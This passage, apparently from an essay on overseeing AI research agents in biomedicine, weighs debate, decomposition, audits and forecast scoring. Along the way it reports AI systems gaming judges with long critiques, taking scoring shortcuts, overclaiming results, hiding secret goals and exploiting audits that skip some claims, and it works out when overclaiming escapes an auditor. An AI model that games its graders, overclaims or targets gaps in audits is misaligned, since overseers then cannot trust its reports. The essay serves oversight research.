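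In early runs, the critic also won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long critiques. The team stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that such a limit can keep a critic from explaining its point clearly, which would be a serious drawback in a dispute about confounding. The team could see when the judge was being fooled because it knew the right answers. A team training an agent on untested drug hypotheses would have no way to tell whether a rising reward meant rising accuracy.

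### Splitting the question into parts

The idea behind decomposition is that people who can't judge a whole report may be able to judge its parts. An AI system breaks the question into smaller ones, people answer those they can, and the system combines the answers. For drug X, the smaller questions might look like this.

| Part of the question | How someone could check it |
|---|---|
| Do the cited papers support the report? | Read the papers |
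| Does the code produce the stated difference in scarring? | Rerun the code |
| Did drug X reduce collagen without harming the cells? | Examine the cell data |
| Did people on drug X drink less than the others? | Ask them, since nobody recorded it |
| Does drug X slow scarring in patients? | Run a trial |

A careful team could answer the questions about papers, code and cells in a few days. The question about drinking needs new data, and the question about patients is the same as the original question. Splitting up the original question shows which parts of the report people can trust, but it doesn't make the hardest part easier to verify.

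In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested decomposition as part of a study with more than 420 people. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts and answered them. People then answered the parts it was less than 80% sure of, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined the answers. The team used this method on the questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, 18 points on a very hard exam and 10 points on factual questions that required searching. It fell by almost 42 points on graduate-level science questions, although the team tried only about 15 of these. Over the full set of questions, the combined system scored 69.2%, against 68.9% for the model alone.

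Decomposition made no difference when the task was to detect deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI system might have a hidden purpose, the model produced questions about gardening and none about whether the system was behaving suspiciously. A list of questions about drug X could have the same gap. An agent might break a report into 20 sensible questions but include none about which patients had disappeared from the records, and people who answered all 20 correctly would still reach the wrong conclusion. The people in Xu's study had no special expertise, and a liver specialist might notice what was missing. But the specialist would have to look beyond the list, and so do much of the work that decomposition was supposed to save.

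Another approach is to divide the work among specialists. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses problems that no single expert can fully verify. Its method relies on specialists often being able to rule out an answer without knowing the right one. A toxicologist might reject drug X because the necessary dose would damage the kidneys, without knowing anything about scarring. This is a good way to eliminate bad proposals, but if five specialists find no fault, they have shown only that drug X has none of the faults they know how to look for.

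Specialists' time is also scarce, so a laboratory might use a program to decide what they see. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gives such a program two goals. The first and more important is to avoid discarding valid solutions, which are rare, and the second is to spare experts from reviewing invalid ones. This order makes sense for drug research because experts can still reject a bad idea that the program passes on, but they will never see a good one that it discards.

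### Training on tasks that people can check

Developers could instead train an agent only on tasks where they can verify its work. They might ask it to summarise papers, rerun published analyses and predict the results of finished experiments, then reward accuracy and penalise overclaiming. After training, they would ask it about drug X and hope it is just as careful. This works only if both the agent's ability and its honesty carry over to the harder task, and the evidence that ability carries over is quite different from the evidence that honesty does.

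What language models learn from questions at one level of difficulty carries over poorly to questions at very different levels. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the results of thousands of language models to sort the questions in six tests into ten levels of difficulty, then trained models on one level at a time. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less as the gap widened. When the gap was large, models sometimes did worse than before the training. The trained models were fairly small, but the results suggest that practice on textbook biology may do little to improve an agent's judgement about a new cause of disease.

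The results for honesty are more encouraging. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They later gave it secret goals in long, unrelated tasks and told it to keep them hidden. When asked, the trained model almost always admitted to having a secret goal, and it rarely claimed to have one when it didn't. It scored 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both. The original model always denied having a secret goal and scored 0.

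*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. A developer who wants honest reports about drugs may therefore do better to teach an agent the reasons for caution than to train it on sample reports.

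Some overclaiming is also easy to detect, which makes it good training material. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that uses real requests from scientists, checks among other things whether an agent's claims match the files it produced. The share of assessments that found overclaiming ranged from 6.4% to 68.2% across models, and more capable models weren't consistently better. Claude Opus 5 and an OpenAI model had almost the same overall score, but their overclaiming rates were 32.6% and 9.7%, respectively. Developers can evidently reduce this kind of overclaiming without making a model less useful.

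An honest agent can still be wrong about drug X. Li's model could confess its secret goal because the goal was in its instructions, but no agent has been told whether drug X works, so an honest one can at most give a sincere estimate, which is only as good as the evidence behind it. No one can confirm that an agent's carefulness has carried over to such questions without testing its answers. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) addresses this problem mathematically by analyzing how many checkable tasks a system must learn from before it does well on related ones. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the checked and unchecked tasks are connected, and in biomedicine people don't know that connection.

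An experiment at Anthropic shows how a method can work well where results are easy to check and help little elsewhere. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine AI agents to find ways of training a strong model with only a weaker model's judgements. They scored each method from 0 (no better than the weak model) to 1 (as good as training on the right answers). Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, the improvement was only half a point, which could have been noise. The agents also looked for shortcuts. On mathematics problems, for example, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, which let them score well without solving the research problem they had been given.

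### Errors that reviewers miss

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, published in May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan to have AI agents do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents would gather evidence on whether the next generation of AI is safe, and people would rely on that evidence when deciding whether to release it. The paper argues that the conclusion could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone, because some tasks have no clear criteria for success and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Deciding whether an untested biomedical hypothesis is true is a similar task, so the record of biomedicine offers a way to test this argument.

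They claim that errors become concentrated among the kinds reviewers miss. Training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the others. Review has the same effect even without training. Suppose a batch of reports contains 50 errors of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 50 of a kind they catch 10% of the time. After review, 50 errors remain, and 45 of them are the kind reviewers usually miss.

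The heart-rhythm drugs fit this pattern well, since the harm was in deaths, which regulators had not required the companies to count. The evidence about agents is weaker. Kosmos was less accurate in its interpretations than in its calculations, which fits the argument, but interpretations are also harder to get right. Some of OpenScientist's mistakes, such as reading empty cells as zeros, were crude enough for an auditor to find. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can still catch many AI errors fairly easily, but expect this to change as tasks get harder.

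They also expect agents to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, so reviewers won't think to look for them. In biomedicine, for example, one agent used a single fruit fly to represent a whole group, and another gave three very different answers to the same request for Ebola sequences. A trained biologist would rarely do either. But many of the agents' other errors are familiar, such as treating cells from the same brain as independent. Reviewers often miss familiar errors too, so access to the code and data probably matters more than whether a mistake resembles a human one.

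Another concern is that agents' errors are correlated, because copies of a model share their training. In the Anthropic experiment, agents that chose their own starting points soon converged on a few ideas, and the team had to assign each agent a different direction to prevent this. Human scientists have the same problem to a lesser degree. For example, dozens of laboratories published breast cancer signatures that mostly measured how fast tumours grow.

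The biomedical record most strongly supports the last part of the argument, that people can combine sound pieces of evidence into an overconfident conclusion. The early beta-carotene studies mostly reported their data correctly, but people erred by treating them as independent evidence of a causal effect when they could all share the same confounder.

Decomposition and debate both leave this problem to whoever combines the answers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are related. With drug X, a judge could assess every study correctly and still not know how much the studies overlap. The problem is worse when an agent cites 400 papers, because no person can trace what they all have in common.

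### Biology eventually gives an answer

Bowkis and colleagues observe that science has usually corrected its mistakes by building on results and discovering which ones fail. They worry that alignment researchers may not get that chance, because releasing a dangerous AI system could cause a catastrophe before anyone notices the mistake. By contrast, a large enough trial will probably expose a false claim that a drug works, and investigators can limit the harm by testing in stages.

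This makes biology a good place to measure oversight methods. Judges could read a debate about a hypothesis and record their verdict, and a laboratory could then run the experiment. After enough hypotheses, the laboratory would know whether debate had made the judges more accurate, which nobody can learn from questions that are never answered. Suppose debate raises accuracy from 60% to 70% on a set of hypotheses of which half are true. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, a laboratory would need about 350 hypotheses, each judged by one person with the debate and another without it. At the Brazilian project's $2,100 per replication, the experiments would cost about $740,000.

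Researchers could save most of that money by using results that already exist. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research that is too recent to be in a model's training data. Drug companies' unpublished experiments would also work, and they include failures that journals rarely print. The history of beta-carotene would not work, because the outcome is in every current model's training data.

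Laboratories should start with questions that can be answered quickly. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes problems that have a final test whose results come too slowly or cost too much to guide the next attempt. Much of medicine is like this, but protein binding is an exception. Researchers could have two models debate which designs will bind, and find out within a month whether the debates helped.

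Success there would be encouraging but would not show that the method works on patients' outcomes or on the safety of AI systems. A judge who predicts cell tests well may still predict trials poorly, as doctors who trusted heart recordings did. The models might also argue more honestly when they can tell that a test will follow. A good experiment would therefore also test claims from some debates in which the models had no sign that a test would follow.

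### How often would someone have to audit?

Since laboratories can't test everything, they need to know how much checking is enough to discourage overclaiming. The following calculation is an illustration. Suppose an agent gains *g* from an overclaim that goes unnoticed and loses *L* if someone catches it. An auditor checks a random share *a* of all claims, and an audit catches an overclaim with probability *d*. On average, an overclaim then brings:

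(1 − *ad*)*g* − *adL*

An honest claim brings 0 on this scale, so overclaiming stops paying when:

*a* > *g* / (*d*(*g* + *L*))

If *g* is 1 and *L* is 9, and audits catch half of all overclaims, the auditor has to check more than 20% of claims to make overclaiming unprofitable. Peer reviewers found about 30% of the major errors planted in medical papers, and at that rate the auditor would need to check about a third of claims. The auditor can therefore check fewer claims if each audit is more likely to catch an overclaim. If audits catch only 10%, an agent that overclaims breaks even when every claim is checked. Below that rate, overclaiming pays off even when every claim is checked, unless the penalty also rises.

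The calculation assumes that auditors never penalize an honest claim. Suppose they wrongly flag 20% of the honest claims they audit and impose the same penalty of 9. With 50% detection, the required audit rate rises from 20% to about 31%. With 10% detection, honesty becomes the worse choice at any audit rate, because auditors penalize honest agents more often than dishonest ones.

A larger penalty would reduce the auditing needed. With *L* at 99, auditing just over 10% of claims would be enough even at 10% detection. But Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found that strong incentives can also cause false alarms. They trained small models to judge whether computer programs were correct. A model got a fixed reward for answering "correct", which nobody checked, and a different reward for answering "buggy" if it also gave an input that made the program fail. By simple arithmetic,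 a model should stay honest if the reward for finding a bug, multiplied by the chance of finding one, exceeds the reward for saying "correct". In seven sets of experiments on logic, programs and school mathematics, no model above that threshold ended up bluffing. But when the expected reward for finding a bug was three times the reward for saying "correct", the models also called about half of the correct programs buggy.

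An agent penalized very heavily for overclaiming might likewise call every hypothesis doubtful. Its reports would contain no overclaims, but they wouldn't help anyone choose a drug.

The formula also assumes that the agent responds to its average gain. This describes training fairly well, because training reinforces whatever earns more reward, but it describes a company whose managers believe their own announcement less well. The formula further assumes that an audit can recognise overclaiming. When the audit is an experiment, one failure is weak evidence of overclaiming, because an agent that correctly gives hypotheses a 70% chance will still be wrong about three times in ten. A laboratory has to compare many predictions with their results to tell whether an agent is overconfident or unlucky.

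### Scoring forecasts before the experiment

A laboratory can ask the agent for a probability before each experiment. Zitnik and colleagues already propose that AI systems keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it, and adding a dated forecast would take almost no extra work. The usual score is the squared error, (*p* − outcome)², where *p* is the forecast and the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better.

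As an illustration, suppose 10% of the hypotheses are true. An agent that always says 90% has a small penalty of 0.01 when it is right and a large one of 0.81 when it is wrong:

0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73

An agent that always says 10% does much better:

0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09

If a hypothesis has a true chance *q* of success, the agent gets the lowest average penalty by reporting exactly *q*. The score therefore rewards honesty without anyone having to judge how the report was written.

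Rahman and colleagues scored their human judges this way. Judges who had heard a debate averaged 0.231, and those who had heard one adviser averaged 0.335. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so judges given one-sided advice did worse than if they had expressed complete uncertainty.

However, an agent can score well without being useful. The agent that gives every hypothesis a 10% chance is well calibrated, but it doesn't help a laboratory choose what to test. Suppose a better agent gives 20 of 100 hypotheses a 40% chance, and eight of them are true, while it gives the other 80 a 2.5% chance, and two of them are true. Its average penalty is 0.068, only slightly lower than the first agent's 0.09, yet a laboratory that tested the 20 hypotheses it rated most likely would find eight of the ten true ones. Laboratories should therefore check how well an agent separates true hypotheses from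 false ones, as well as its average score.

These figures assume that the experiment reveals the truth. With the usual error rates, 12.5% of the tests would come out positive although only 10% of the hypotheses are true, so the agent is predicting test results rather than the truth. An agent that knows a laboratory's dye gives false readings would score better by predicting those readings than by predicting the correct ones.

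### What happens when people choose what to test

Both calculations are unreliable if the tested claims aren't a fair sample. Laboratories nearly always test the hypotheses that look best, and for good reason. Suppose experts pick ten of an agent's 100 hypotheses and six prove true, close to the success rate in Co-Scientist's early tests. The agent that assigns 90% to every hypothesis now scores 0.33, and the one that assigns 10% scores 0.49. The overconfident agent looks better because the experts removed most of its mistakes before scoring. POPPER's e-values have a similar weakness, since a failed test can count against a hypothesis only if it is recorded.

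An agent can also avoid blame because only some hypotheses are tested. If it rates a true hypothesis at 1% and the laboratory therefore never tests it, the agent isn't penalized for the mistake. Audits can miss errors in the same way. An auditor might check 20% of all claims but choose only claims about cells, because those are cheap to test. No claims about patients are then audited, and an agent or company that notices this can overclaim about patients without the audit catching it.

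The remedy is to choose some tests at random, as in the earlier proposals to test some lower-ranked or randomly chosen findings. A laboratory with 100 hypotheses could test its ten favourites and nine drawn at random from the other 90, then count each of those nine results ten times because it stands for ten hypotheses. On average, this gives the same score as testing all 100, with only 19 experiments. The estimate is noisy because one surprising success among the nine counts as ten, so the laboratory would need many rounds before it could trust the result. Every hypothesis must also have some chance of being tested, which no ethics committee would allow in patients.
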